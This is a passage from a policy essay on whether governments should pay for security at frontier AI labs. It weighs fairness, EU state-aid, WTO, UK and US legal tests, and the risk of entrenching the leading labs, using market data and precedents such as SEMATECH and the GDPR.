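Other objections would apply even if the government helped every lab.

One reason government-funded security for frontier AI labs can be unfair is that the labs can pay for it themselves. Francis concedes that they are "remarkably well-funded businesses" with valuations close to $1 trillion. The $300 million upgrade would be about 0.03% of that. A valuation isn't cash, and a $30 billion SL5 data center would be a serious expense even for a company that size, but most security measures cost far less. A lab that can pay may still choose not to, but a mandate would solve that. The government could charge a fee for secret intelligence and other help that labs can't buy elsewhere.

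Francis wants subsidies for a different reason. Chinese labs that give their models away could take the revenue that pays for American training, so the US government might guarantee or finance training runs. This argument would justify paying for security only if competition left the labs unable to afford it themselves.

Another complaint is that taxpayers pay while shareholders keep the gain. In the example, shareholders get $100 million of protection free. But the government could bill the lab for that $100 million, and taxpayers would then pay $200 million for a $900 million public benefit. The complaint is therefore about the terms of the deal. Better terms would be hard to set, though, because the lab knows more than the government about what the protection is worth and would have an incentive to understate it.

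Public ownership is another way for the public to keep the gain, and the data centers IFP proposes would belong to the government. Sitaraman and Pascal go much further in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They want publicly owned and operated data centers and models alongside the private ones, and they want the private industry regulated like public utilities. They argue that relying on unregulated "national champions" poses considerable national security risks. Someone who agrees with them might accept paying to secure a public facility but object to paying to secure a private one.

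The last complaint is that support rewards the firms that created the hazard. Sitaraman and Pascal note that the heads of leading labs have warned of catastrophic risks from AI while building it as quickly as they can. In Britain, a subsidy for energy or the environment must not relieve a company of its liabilities as a polluter, according to the government's guide, *Subsidy Control rules*. A lab isn't quite a polluter, since a thief would do the harm, but a company that stores explosives also has to pay for its own fence to keep thieves out.

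The incentive is also a problem, because a lab has slightly less reason to avoid building more dangerous models if they bring it more free protection. But refusing to protect the lab would be an odd punishment, since the public would suffer 90% of the loss in the example. It would make more sense to protect the model and charge the company.

### Defense as a public duty

Defenders of government-funded security often argue that the state has a duty to defend the country. The navy doesn't bill a port for chasing off a submarine, and few people expect a software company to fight a foreign intelligence service alone. This is a good argument for public counterintelligence, but a weaker one for paying for guards and buildings, since shopkeepers buy their own locks even though the police protect them from burglars. The government also owes this duty to everyone, so it can't justify helping one lab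 and not another.

A better answer to the charge of favoritism is that labs get help according to the threat they face, not their merit, just as a hospital treats the sickest patients first. This reply in effect denies that the excluded developers are comparable. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a government-backed project to build superintelligence might involve, states that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". If so, all of them need help, and a program that helped only two would be hard to defend. But the claim covers only frontier labs, so it can't show that smaller developers are safe. The reply also depends on officials actually ranking labs by threat.

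Defenders can also argue that the public benefits most from the protection. That is probably right when a model could help kill large numbers of people, although nobody has a good estimate of how the losses would divide between the lab and the public. But public benefit justifies the spending more than the choice of recipient. If protecting Lab C would benefit the public as much as protecting Lab A, public benefit is no reason to prefer Lab A.

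### Selectivity in European law

European law separates the question of whether a measure singles out certain firms from whether it is acceptable anyway. Arguments about favoritism tend to mix the two.

Article 107(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restricts "state aid". The *Commission Notice on the notion of State aid* (2016) sets out how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, identifies it. A measure is state aid only if it meets all of the following conditions. The recipient must be an "undertaking", meaning that it offers goods or services on a market. The measure must come from the state and use public resources. It must also give the recipient an advantage, do so selectively, distort or threaten to distort competition, and affect trade between member states.

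According to Lexxion's *Selectivity Requires Comparison*, the EU's Court of Justice considers a measure selective if it favors some firms over others in "a comparable factual and legal situation", judged by the objective of the rules in question. This test is close to the premise about comparable developers. The Court also requires the Commission to give at least brief reasons on comparability when it opens an investigation, according to Lexxion.

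Aid can be selective even if the government doesn't name the firms that will receive it. If a tax break applies only to investments above a high threshold, the Commission may treat it as selective in practice, because only firms with a lot of money can use it. The Special Compute Zones, with their 5-gigawatt minimum, would probably be selective for the same reason. A program would probably also be selective if it let officials decide who qualifies under vague criteria, as the American memorandum NSPM-11 does with its offer to protect "cutting-edge" AI. Aid for one sector is still selective even if the criteria are objective and any number of firms can apply.

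Almost any security program for AI developers would therefore count as selective, even a fair one. This classification subjects the program to review, and the decision on whether to allow it comes later.

Article 107(2) makes some aid lawful, including compensation for damage from natural disasters and other exceptional occurrences. Article 107(3) allows the Commission to approve other kinds, such as aid for poor regions, important projects of common European interest, or the development of certain economic activities. The law firm CMS describes the system as a general ban on aid that the Commission has not authorized in advance, except for the categories covered by its block exemptions.

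### Specificity at the World Trade Organization

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules use a similar idea, called specificity. They define a subsidy as a financial contribution from a government, or a form of income or price support, that confers a benefit. Under Article 1.2 of the subsidies agreement, which is part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the restrictions apply only to subsidies that are specific to an enterprise, an industry, or a group of enterprises or industries.

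*Article 2 of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (McBride and Wickes, 2018) explains that a subsidy is specific if the government or its legislation explicitly limits access to certain enterprises. It generally isn't specific if objective criteria determine who qualifies and how much they get, qualification is automatic, and officials stick to the criteria. A subsidy that looks general can still be specific in practice if few firms use it or if some get disproportionately large amounts. Investigators also look at how often officials refuse applications, and why.

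A footnote in the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* defines objective criteria as neutral, "economic in nature and horizontal in application", and gives the size of an enterprise as an example. The European Commission, by contrast, lists size among the restrictions that make a measure selective under EU law. A test for dangerous AI capabilities probably wouldn't meet the WTO definition, because it isn't economic and applies to only one industry.

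The WTO test would do little for an excluded developer. Only governments can bring WTO disputes, and unless a subsidy depends on exports or on using domestic goods, the complaining country must show that the subsidy harmed its interests. The agreement also covers only trade in goods, while AI labs mostly sell services. Even within that scope, WTO subsidy disciplines "do not really work", according to the chapter *The Concept Design of International Rules on State Intervention in the Economy*.

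### The British principles and their security exemption

The UK's *Subsidy Control Act 2022* defines a subsidy much as the EU defines state aid, and includes the provision of goods or services. Free red-teaming from the government could therefore be a subsidy, unless the lab could have got it on the same terms in the market. Assistance isn't specific, and so isn't a subsidy, if "principles inherent to the design of the arrangements" justify treating firms differently. Defenders of threat-based support could try to use this exception, but it might not cover a grant to firms that ministers had simply picked.

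In Britain, the public authority giving a subsidy decides for itself whether it complies with seven principles. The subsidy should:

- address a market failure or a concern about equity
- be proportionate and no larger than necessary
- change what the recipient does
- not normally pay for what the recipient would have funded anyway
- be the least distorting way to meet its objective
- minimize harm to competition and investment within the UK
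- do more good than harm.

This list covers several of the objections to lab subsidies. The externality argument fits the first principle well. The complaint about rich companies falls under the rule against paying for what a lab would have bought anyway, which has to be applied to each item in the lab's budget. The requirement to find the least distorting method would probably be the hardest to meet, because officials would have to explain why a mandate, or a facility open to more developers, would not work.

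Outside certain sensitive sectors, a public authority must refer any subsidy above £25 million to the Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the Competition and Markets Authority. The unit has 30 working days to publish a report, and the public authority must wait another five before paying, but it can ignore the advice. A competitor can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the decision to give the subsidy, usually within a month of its publication. The tribunal examines whether the subsidy was lawful rather than whether it was a good idea, and can order the public authority to recover the money. TLT's *UK subsidy control* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority's first review, which ran to March 2026, found the system broadly working as designed.

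A lab security grant might bypass all of this, because section 45 of the Act exempts any subsidy given "for the purpose of safeguarding national security" from the requirements, including the duty to publish it. The exemption for natural disasters is stricter and leaves the publication duty in place. The government is also more cautious about a similar exemption in procurement law. The *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026) lists AI data centers among purchases with security implications, but tells departments to justify each use of the exemption, keep a written record of their reasons, and not use it to secure economic benefits for themselves. That guidance is for purchases, so it doesn't bind a minister who gives a subsidy under section 45.

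### Equal protection and competition rules in the United States

The United States has no general law against selective subsidies, so an excluded developer would have to rely on the Constitution or on the rules for a particular grant or contract.

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts hold the federal government to the same standard under the Fifth. But courts look closely only at laws that burden a fundamental right or classify people by certain characteristics, such as race. They give most economic laws "rational-basis review", which means they uphold a law if the line the government drew could rationally serve a legitimate purpose. The challenger has to rule out every conceivable reason for drawing the line there, and the government doesn't have to prove that its stated reason was the real one.

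This standard is very favorable to incumbents. In *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), the city banned pushcart food sellers from the French Quarter but exempted those who had worked there for at least eight years. Only two vendors qualified. A vendor who had worked there for two years sued and lost in the Supreme Court, which thought the city could reasonably believe that the older businesses had become part of the district's charm. A government protecting the two labs with the most dangerous models would have a much stronger reason than New Orleans did.

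A single company can also sue if officials deliberately treated it differently from similar companies, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). It has to show that the difference had no rational basis. An excluded lab would struggle to do this if the government could plausibly say that the labs it protected faced a greater threat.

The rules on federal spending are stricter but patchy. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires "full and open competition" for federal contracts, with exceptions for urgent needs, national security and goods that only one supplier can provide. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office. These rules protect companies that want to sell to the government, but most security support would be help that the government gives to companies.

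The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 encourages competition for grants, and federal regulations generally call for public notice and a merit review of applications. But Congress can name a recipient or authorize an award without competition. Free services such as red teaming don't fit procurement or grant rules well, because the agency isn't buying anything and may not be giving out money. These services are the easiest kind of support to withhold from a rival, and their poor fit with the rules makes them among the hardest to challenge.

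### A grant to two named labs

Suppose an EU member state gives Lab A and Lab B €3 billion each to build their own SL5 data centers. Lab C has an equally dangerous model and asks for the same but gets nothing. The table applies Article 107(1) to this case.

| Condition | Facts of the grant | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Undertaking | Both labs sell access to their models | Yes |
| State origin and resources | A ministry chose the labs and paid from its budget | Yes |
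| Advantage | No ordinary investor would give away €3 billion | Yes |
| Selectivity | The ministry named two firms | Yes |
| Distortion of competition | The money spares two of three rivals a large expense | Yes |
| Effect on trade | The labs sell across the EU | Yes |

At this stage the Commission considers only the grant's effect on the labs, not the ministry's security purpose. A subsidy counts as an advantage even if the firm would not have made the investment without it, so the labs cannot argue that they gained nothing because they would never have built to SL5 without the grant. The Commission also does not need to show that the labs gained market share.

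The labs could also argue that the money merely compensates them for a public service. Under the Court of Justice's *Altmark* judgment, the state would have to define the service clearly, set the payment formula in advance and pay no more than the cost plus a reasonable profit. It would also have to hold a tender or base the payment on the costs of a typical well-run firm. There was no tender here, and a lab guarding its own models is hard to describe as a public service in the legal sense.

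The grant is therefore state aid, and the member state has to notify the Commission and wait for approval before paying. The exception for disasters and exceptional occurrences wouldn't help, because it covers damage that has already happened. The exception for important projects of common European interest would be difficult to use for a secret building, because such projects normally involve several member states and benefit more than the recipients. The exception for aid to develop an economic activity fits better. The Commission would look at whether the labs needed the money, whether the amount was proportionate and how much the grant harmed competition. The ministry's case would probably be weakest on its treatment of Lab C, and an open call with published criteria would have made that case stronger.

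National security could matter before any of this, because Article 107 doesn't apply when the state exercises public powers. The Commission's examples include the army and the police. Soldiers who patrol the area around a data center are doing the state's own work, although they could still raise a question of aid if they replaced guards the lab would otherwise have hired. Running a commercial AI data center looks more like operating a broadcasting network than running an army. In a decision that Lexxion's *How to Determine Selectivity* describes, the Commission found that operating a broadcasting network was neither a state prerogative nor something only a state could do.

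The member state could also invoke Article 346 of the same treaty, which allows measures necessary to protect its essential security interests in connection with arms, munitions and war material. Such measures must not harm competition in products that aren't specifically military. A data center used only for military models might qualify, but Labs A and B would use theirs for the models they sell to ordinary customers. Article 346 also lets a state withhold information if disclosure would damage its essential security interests, so the ministry could keep its threat assessments secret. But it would then have less evidence to show the Commission why Labs A and B needed help and Lab C did not.

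If the United States made the same grant, Article 107 wouldn't apply, though the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the Commission investigate foreign subsidies that distort competition in the EU. If British ministers made it, they could invoke section 45 at the outset, and Lab C would probably have to convince a court that the ministers' real purpose wasn't national security.

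## How security support could strengthen the leading labs

The claim that security support would entrench the leading labs, unlike the complaint about fairness, is a prediction that their advantage would grow and last for reasons other than better products.

A lab can be large without being entrenched. According to Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's share of the market for AI models sold to businesses fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, when Anthropic led with 32%. If customers moved because they preferred Anthropic's models, Anthropic's rise was ordinary success. Anthropic would be entrenched if it later kept its lead because the government had given it a secure building that its rivals could not afford.

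The distinction is less clear when security is part of the product. A bank might reasonably prefer a lab whose models spies can't alter. If the lab paid for that security itself, it won the bank's business by competing, but if the government provided it and refused it to an equally exposed rival, the lab owes at least part of its advantage to the government's choice.

### Lower costs and faster research

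Support helps a lab most directly by covering security costs that its rivals have to pay themselves. This frees money only if the lab would otherwise have paid those costs, because of a law, a customer's demand or its own judgment. At least part of the cost also has to be fixed, meaning that it doesn't shrink with the size of the firm. A small lab needs fewer guards than a large one, but a team that watches for intruders around the clock has a minimum cost whatever the lab's size.

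The saving from government-funded security may be too small to matter to a leading lab. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a saving of $500 million a year is less than five days of revenue. It is also about 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Free security would therefore do less to entrench a leading lab than leaving a rival to pay for its own security, if the rival has such costs.

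Support could also speed up a lab's research. Strict security takes up researchers' time. IFP's sprint proposal, for example, includes limits on how fast data can leave systems that hold weights, networks with no outside connection for the most sensitive work, and background checks on staff. Suppose, for illustration, that such controls slow a lab's research by 10%, and that government tools reduce this to 3%. The lab would regain three to four weeks of work a year, which could determine who releases the better model first.

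But this holds only for a lab that would have adopted strict controls anyway. A lab with looser controls would slow down when it accepted the support, because it would have to vet new hires and fix whatever the government's red team found, and an unprotected rival would gain on it. IFP argues for the program on the grounds that labs underinvest in security today. If so, many recipients would start with loose controls, and voluntary support could slow the leaders at first.

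### A government seal and an implied guarantee

A lab that passed the NSA's tests could tell customers so. In a 2024 Menlo Ventures survey that Willison (2024) quotes, 46% of organizations named security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, slightly more than named price or performance. Many of them were probably thinking of their own data, though, which wouldn't be exposed if China stole a model's weights. Sabotage is a more direct threat to customers, because a backdoor in a model could harm anyone who uses it.

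A seal wins business only if buyers know about it, care about it and can't find the same assurance elsewhere. Buyers won't know about a classified test result. Government contracts are different, because an agency can refuse to consider any bidder without the seal. Among private buyers, persuading a few very large ones might be enough. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) used spending data from Ramp, a business payments company, and found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Some foreign customers might instead avoid a lab that works closely with American intelligence.

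Security support could also make borrowing cheaper for a leading lab. If the government guards a lab's models as a national asset, lenders may assume that it would also rescue the lab from bankruptcy, and charge the lab less interest. A lab that owed $50 billion would save $500 million a year if its interest rate were one percentage point lower.

This matters only if the lab depends on outside money and investors believe the government would protect the company as well as its models. OpenAI meets the first condition, since it still has very large losses. The second is doubtful, because if a protected lab failed, the government could have its weights moved to a secure buyer and let the lenders take the loss. A rescue is more likely if agencies can't work without the lab. Sitaraman and Pascal describe how a sole contractor can demand concessions and higher prices because the government has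 no alternative. Francis's proposal for the government to guarantee training runs would give investors an explicit promise. Without one, this is the most speculative way support could entrench a lab. Good evidence for it would be protected labs borrowing more cheaply than unprotected labs with similar finances.

### When a subsidized standard becomes compulsory

In August 2026, IFP recommended that defense and intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centers agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and build a prototype in a government facility. The guidelines would be voluntary, but legislators might make them law once a few labs had shown that they could meet them. If the government had paid for those labs to do so, every later firm would have to meet the same requirements at its own expense.

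Economists call the general problem raising rivals' costs. A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose an entrant processes a batch of work for $10 and sells it at that price. The incumbent's cost is $8, so it can charge the same price and earn $2. A security rule then adds $3 per batch to the entrant's cost and $1 to the incumbent's. The entrant has to charge $13, the incumbent can match that price, and the incumbent's profit per batch rises to $4. If the government pays the incumbent's extra dollar, the profit is $5. The incumbent may sell fewer batches at the higher price, but its total profit can still rise substantially.

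In this example, the incumbent gains $2 from the rule and $1 from the subsidy. The gain also depends on whether the entrant was the firm holding prices down. If two incumbents with costs of $8 were competing hard, the price would already be close to $8, and the rule would raise it only to about $9. The entrant might still be shut out, but neither incumbent could profit much from that while the other was undercutting it.

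Much of the cost of security is a yearly expense that doesn't depend on how much a lab sells, so it gives an entrant little reason to raise its price. The harm to competition comes later, when investors decide not to fund the next training run or a new firm decides not to enter. This harm is harder to see than a price increase because no one can count the firms that would have entered.

A security rule would exclude rivals most completely if it controlled access to something they need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could let companies gather large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply with frontier AI regulation. That regulation would include security requirements that grow stricter over time. Belfield also expects that companies may need help from intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5, but doesn't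 propose limiting that help to some firms. If a government restricted both the chips and the help, a lab that the agencies turned away could not meet the standard and so could not get the chips, however much money it raised from investors.

### Four cases

The following calculation uses invented figures. Meeting a security standard costs any developer $500 million a year. An incumbent has annual revenue of $20 billion, and an entrant has $500 million. Neither would meet the standard unless a law required it. Government support covers the whole cost for any developer that receives it.

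| Case | Incumbent pays | Entrant pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement, no support | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Requirement, no support | $500 million (2.5% of revenue) | $500 million (100% of revenue) | $0 |
| Requirement, support for leaders only | $0 | $500 million (100% of revenue) | $500 million |
| Requirement, support for all exposed developers | $0 | $0 | $1 billion |

Most of the harm to the entrant comes from the requirement itself, which takes all of the entrant's revenue whether or not the government helps the incumbent. Supporting the leaders widens the gap between the two firms' burdens only from 97.5 percentage points of revenue to 100. The effect looks worse in dollars, because two firms that faced the same bill now have costs that differ by $500 million a year, and the incumbent can spend its saving on research or lower prices.

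Supporting every exposed developer, meaning any that has something a hostile state would gain by stealing, removes the gap that the requirement created. Each firm gets $500 million, which is a full year's revenue for the entrant but about nine days' revenue for the incumbent. The government could narrow the gap almost as much for half the price by paying only for the entrant, leaving the incumbent with a bill of 2.5% of its annual revenue.

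If there were no security requirement and the government supported only the leaders, neither firm would have a security bill. The incumbent could gain an advantage only through faster research, a seal of approval or cheaper loans. But customers can impose a standard even when the law does not. If large banks refused to buy from any lab below SL4, the incumbent might pay to qualify while the entrant could not. Supporting the entrant would then let it compete for those customers, making the gap between the firms narrower than if the government had done nothing.

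The 100% figure overstates the burden on some entrants, because a young lab can also draw on its investors' money. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), an AI start-up, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese report on venture funding. A bill of $500 million would take a tenth of that sum each year, which would be painful but possible. The entrant's bill might also be smaller than the incumbent's. If securing its single cluster cost $150 million, the entrant would pay 30% of its revenue, which is still 12 times the incumbent's share.

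### How concentrated frontier development is now

Frontier AI funding is extremely concentrated. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took 43% of the world's venture funding in the first half of 2026. AI companies of every kind took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that investors put into American start-ups in the first three quarters (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). Rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half of the year (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*).

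Newer labs are still raising money. Besides SSI's $5 billion, the French developer Mistral raised about $3.5 billion in the third quarter. But OpenAI's March round was $122 billion, more than 14 times as much as those two combined.

Sales are concentrated too. When businesses pay to use models through their own software, 55% of the money goes to Anthropic, 31% to OpenAI and 9% to Google, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. These three shares give 4,067 (3,025 + 961 + 81). Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The three firms' shares a year earlier (40%, 27% and 21%) give 2,770, so by this measure the market became much more concentrated in one year.

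Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution about its ranking of the labs. An earlier survey by another venture capital firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI at about 56% of business spending on AI models. The two firms disagree about which lab is ahead, but one lab with a 55% or 56% share is enough to put the index above 3,000.

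Payment records show a less settled market. Kharazian reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses that use Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or about half of the paying businesses, paid both. A customer that already uses two suppliers can easily move work between them. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), on earlier Ramp data, also describes businesses switching readily when a model's performance or price changes.

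The average price that Ramp's customers paid for a given amount of AI output fell 21% in a month. Strong competition would produce such a drop, but so would technical progress and a shift toward cheaper models.

A third supplier is also growing quickly. SpaceXAI, the lab that makes Grok, went from 4.1% to 6.3% of Ramp's businesses in one month, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. But SpaceXAI is not a typical entrant. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 615,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic. SpaceXAI's growth shows that a very rich newcomer can still break in, but it is weak evidence about whether a lab with $500 million in revenue could.

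At least three labs are close rivals at the frontier. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 in October 2026 and Google's scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind. Anthropic then set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A lead that changes hands or disappears within weeks isn't entrenched, even if the same few companies keep taking it from each other.

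### Ferguson's case that the danger lies elsewhere

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce American antitrust law. In an August talk, he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to the almost weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). He was more worried about chips, power and construction, where a company could buy control of a bottleneck or use a monopoly to squeeze the labs that depend on it. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in September, but *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it concerns possible harm to consumers.

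The market data support Ferguson's view that the leading labs compete with one another. But selective security support would threaten the entry of new labs, and frequent releases by four large companies are weak evidence about whether a fifth could join them. Three protected labs could compete fiercely for years while a security standard kept everyone else out. When the interviewer asked whether four or five major labs were enough, Ferguson declined to give a number.

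Ferguson did make one argument about entry, which is that the cost of building a competitive model seems to be falling. If so, a fixed security cost would become a larger share of the total over time. If a competitive model costs $5 billion to build and $500 million to secure, security is about 9% of the total. If better methods cut the cost of building the model to $500 million and the security standard stayed the same, security would be half. A country could therefore lose much of the benefit of cheaper models by requiring labs to keep them in expensive facilities.

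The concern about chips and power is well founded. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic and Google also rent from SpaceX, whose own lab competes with both. There is probably enough hardware for more labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the top labs leave a lot of the world's AI computing power to others. But a lab that rents from a competitor can lose its supply if the competitor decides it needs the chips.

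This changes which kinds of security support look dangerous to competition. Unlike a red team, a secure data center affects the supply of chips and electricity. So would the Special Compute Zones, which offer faster permits and help with power plants. If chips and electricity are the bottleneck, a lab that gets a place in one of these projects gains an advantage well beyond better security. In its sprint proposal, IFP also asks the government to consider lists of trusted hardware suppliers with strict security standards. These would reduce the risk of tampered parts, but they could also entrench the chip and server makers that got onto them first, which is the part of the industry Ferguson worries about.

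### Whether fewer labs would be safer

Some people would welcome fewer labs, because each company with a frontier model is another place a spy could steal one, and competition gives each company a reason to cut corners. Belfield compares three ways of organizing frontier development and ranks a single national project first on security, a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies second, and private companies last. A government can impose stricter rules on staff and buildings, and an allied project could concentrate frontier training runs at one heavily guarded cluster.

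These rankings are Belfield's judgments, and Belfield notes that the field has no consensus on the question. Belfield also ranks the national project last on the risk of misuse, because someone could use the power it concentrates to undermine democracy. And the argument is for projects that governments run or share in. If selective support left only two private labs, the country would have the concentration without the public control that is supposed to justify it.

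The effect on theft depends on how many labs there are and how well each one is protected. The table is based on invented yearly chances of a successful theft at each lab and on the assumption that a theft at one lab doesn't make a theft at another more likely.

| Labs | Chance of theft at each | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Five, poorly secured | 10% | 41% |
| Two, poorly secured | 10% | 19% |
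| Five, well secured | 4% | 18% |
| Two, well secured | 4% | 8% |

Securing all five labs reduces the risk about as much as closing three of them. Having only two labs, both well secured, is safer still, so there is some case for fewer labs even when every lab gets help. The case is stronger if the government has only enough experts to secure two, because if the other three stay open and poorly secured, the chance of at least one theft is about 33%. The 33% figure overstates the danger if those three labs have weaker models, since a thief would gain less from stealing those models.

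The calculation also assumes that thefts are independent, and concentration makes that less likely. Two labs that share a secure facility, a cloud provider and approved suppliers may also share a weakness, and an attacker who found it could use it against both.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue more broadly that concentration is itself a security risk. They cite the hack of Microsoft's government customers and the outage at the security company CrowdStrike as examples of what happens when many important users rely on one supplier. They also worry that a supplier could deliberately use its position to undermine government policy, and they cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network in the war in Ukraine as an example of one person having that power. They expect firms that face little competition or regulation to stop innovating, and the United States to eventually lose the lead that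 security support is meant to protect.

None of their examples involves a frontier AI lab, and today's market doesn't fit the description well, since the government can choose among at least three suppliers with similar models. The argument becomes much stronger if the number falls to one or two. A government that then disagreed with its supplier, or discovered that a spy had tampered with the supplier's model, would have no other supplier to turn to.

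Having fewer labs also might not slow the race. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are already close enough to overtake one another with a single release, and losing a lab six months behind them would hardly change that. To slow the race by reducing the number of labs, a government would have to merge or restrain the leaders, and free security would do neither.

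## What subsidies and security rules did to small firms in other industries

No government has paid to secure some AI labs but not others, so the closest evidence on how this would affect competition comes from other industries. American chipmakers ran a research consortium with federal money, a European privacy law made websites warier of small suppliers, and the Pentagon tried to make its contractors prove their networks were secure. Large firms seemed to have an advantage in each case, but the harm to small firms is harder to measure than their complaints suggest.

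### SEMATECH

In the early 1980s Japanese chipmakers were gaining market share quickly, and the Pentagon grew worried about relying on foreign chips. In 1987, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve their manufacturing technology. DARPA paid just under half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year.

Any American-owned chipmaker could apply to join SEMATECH, but the terms favored large ones. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million in chip sales would have paid 2%, and one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers to work at SEMATECH's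 Texas site for a year or more.

Firms that did not join SEMATECH got access to its results later than members did. At first, companies that developed chipmaking equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to nonmembers for a year, and only members could license SEMATECH's know-how for the first two years. SEMATECH later dropped both restrictions, the first in late 1991 after fierce criticism. But members kept the right to buy new equipment first, which gave them a head start of six to nine months. *DRAM Scam*, a 1992 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called SEMATECH's record a warning rather than a blueprint as supporters pushed for five more years of federal money.

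Irwin and Klenow asked whether the subsidy led members to do more research. It might have, if members used the consortium to commit themselves to research that would also benefit their rivals. But if they used it to share research that each would otherwise have done alone, they could have spent less and learned just as much. Sharing would save them money even without a subsidy, so it is a poor reason for the government to pay.

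Membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales, according to a comparison with other American chip firms from 1970 to 1993 that allowed for each firm's age, its past research spending and conditions in the industry that year. Applying a middle figure of 1.4 points to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion gives a cut of about $300 million a year, about three times what the government was contributing.

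If AI labs behaved as the chipmakers did, free security would partly replace security they were already buying. But the chipmakers were spending about a tenth of their sales on research, so they had a lot to cut, whereas labs may be spending too little on security to cut much.

The estimate also has weaknesses, because the data covered 71 firms but only six of SEMATECH's 14 original members, and companies chose whether to join. A later review, *SEMATECH Revisited*, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, since most of Irwin and Klenow's estimates are more than two and a half times their standard errors.

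The fate of SEMATECH's nonmembers matters more for judging entrenchment, but the evidence on it is thin. Members' return on sales rose by five to seven percentage points relative to other firms, but the gap was smaller and less certain when Irwin and Klenow measured profit against assets. The industry was also moving from memory chips toward microprocessors, which probably would have helped Intel even outside the consortium. Nonmembers did not obviously suffer. Their average return on assets was 17.6% before 1988 and 19.0% afterward, and they raised their research spending from 7.4% of sales to 11.3%. These averages leave out any firm that never got started. Still, Micron and LSI Logic quit SEMATECH in 1992 and Harris followed a year later, which suggests that chipmakers did not need membership to survive.

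A head start might do more damage in AI than in chipmaking. The leading labs' best models are often only weeks apart, so giving consortium members a tool to work securely at full speed nine months before other labs could affect several rounds of competition. There are also far fewer AI labs than there were chipmakers, so a consortium that left out two of five frontier developers would exclude much of the market.

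### Europe's data-protection law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. The law limits how companies handle personal data, with fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. It affected the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, because a site that shares its visitors' data with a careless vendor can get into legal trouble. The law offered no subsidy, so this case concerns the effect of a rule alone when customers have to decide which suppliers to trust.

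In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites. Their software opened each site's home page as if from France and recorded which vendors the browser contacted. It did this once just before enforcement began and 13 more times before the end of the year.

Within a week of enforcement, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites mostly dropped small vendors and kept large ones, so concentration on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25%. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell slightly.

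By December almost all of the increase had disappeared, and concentration across all vendors was 0.6% above its starting point. In advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, concentration was still 6.3% higher.

The rebound is difficult to interpret. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to small vendors once they saw little risk of punishment. The market was also growing before the law took effect, and Johnson and colleagues had no comparable group of websites unaffected by the law. They therefore trusted the first week's results more. They measured market share by counting websites rather than money, and they had no data on prices.

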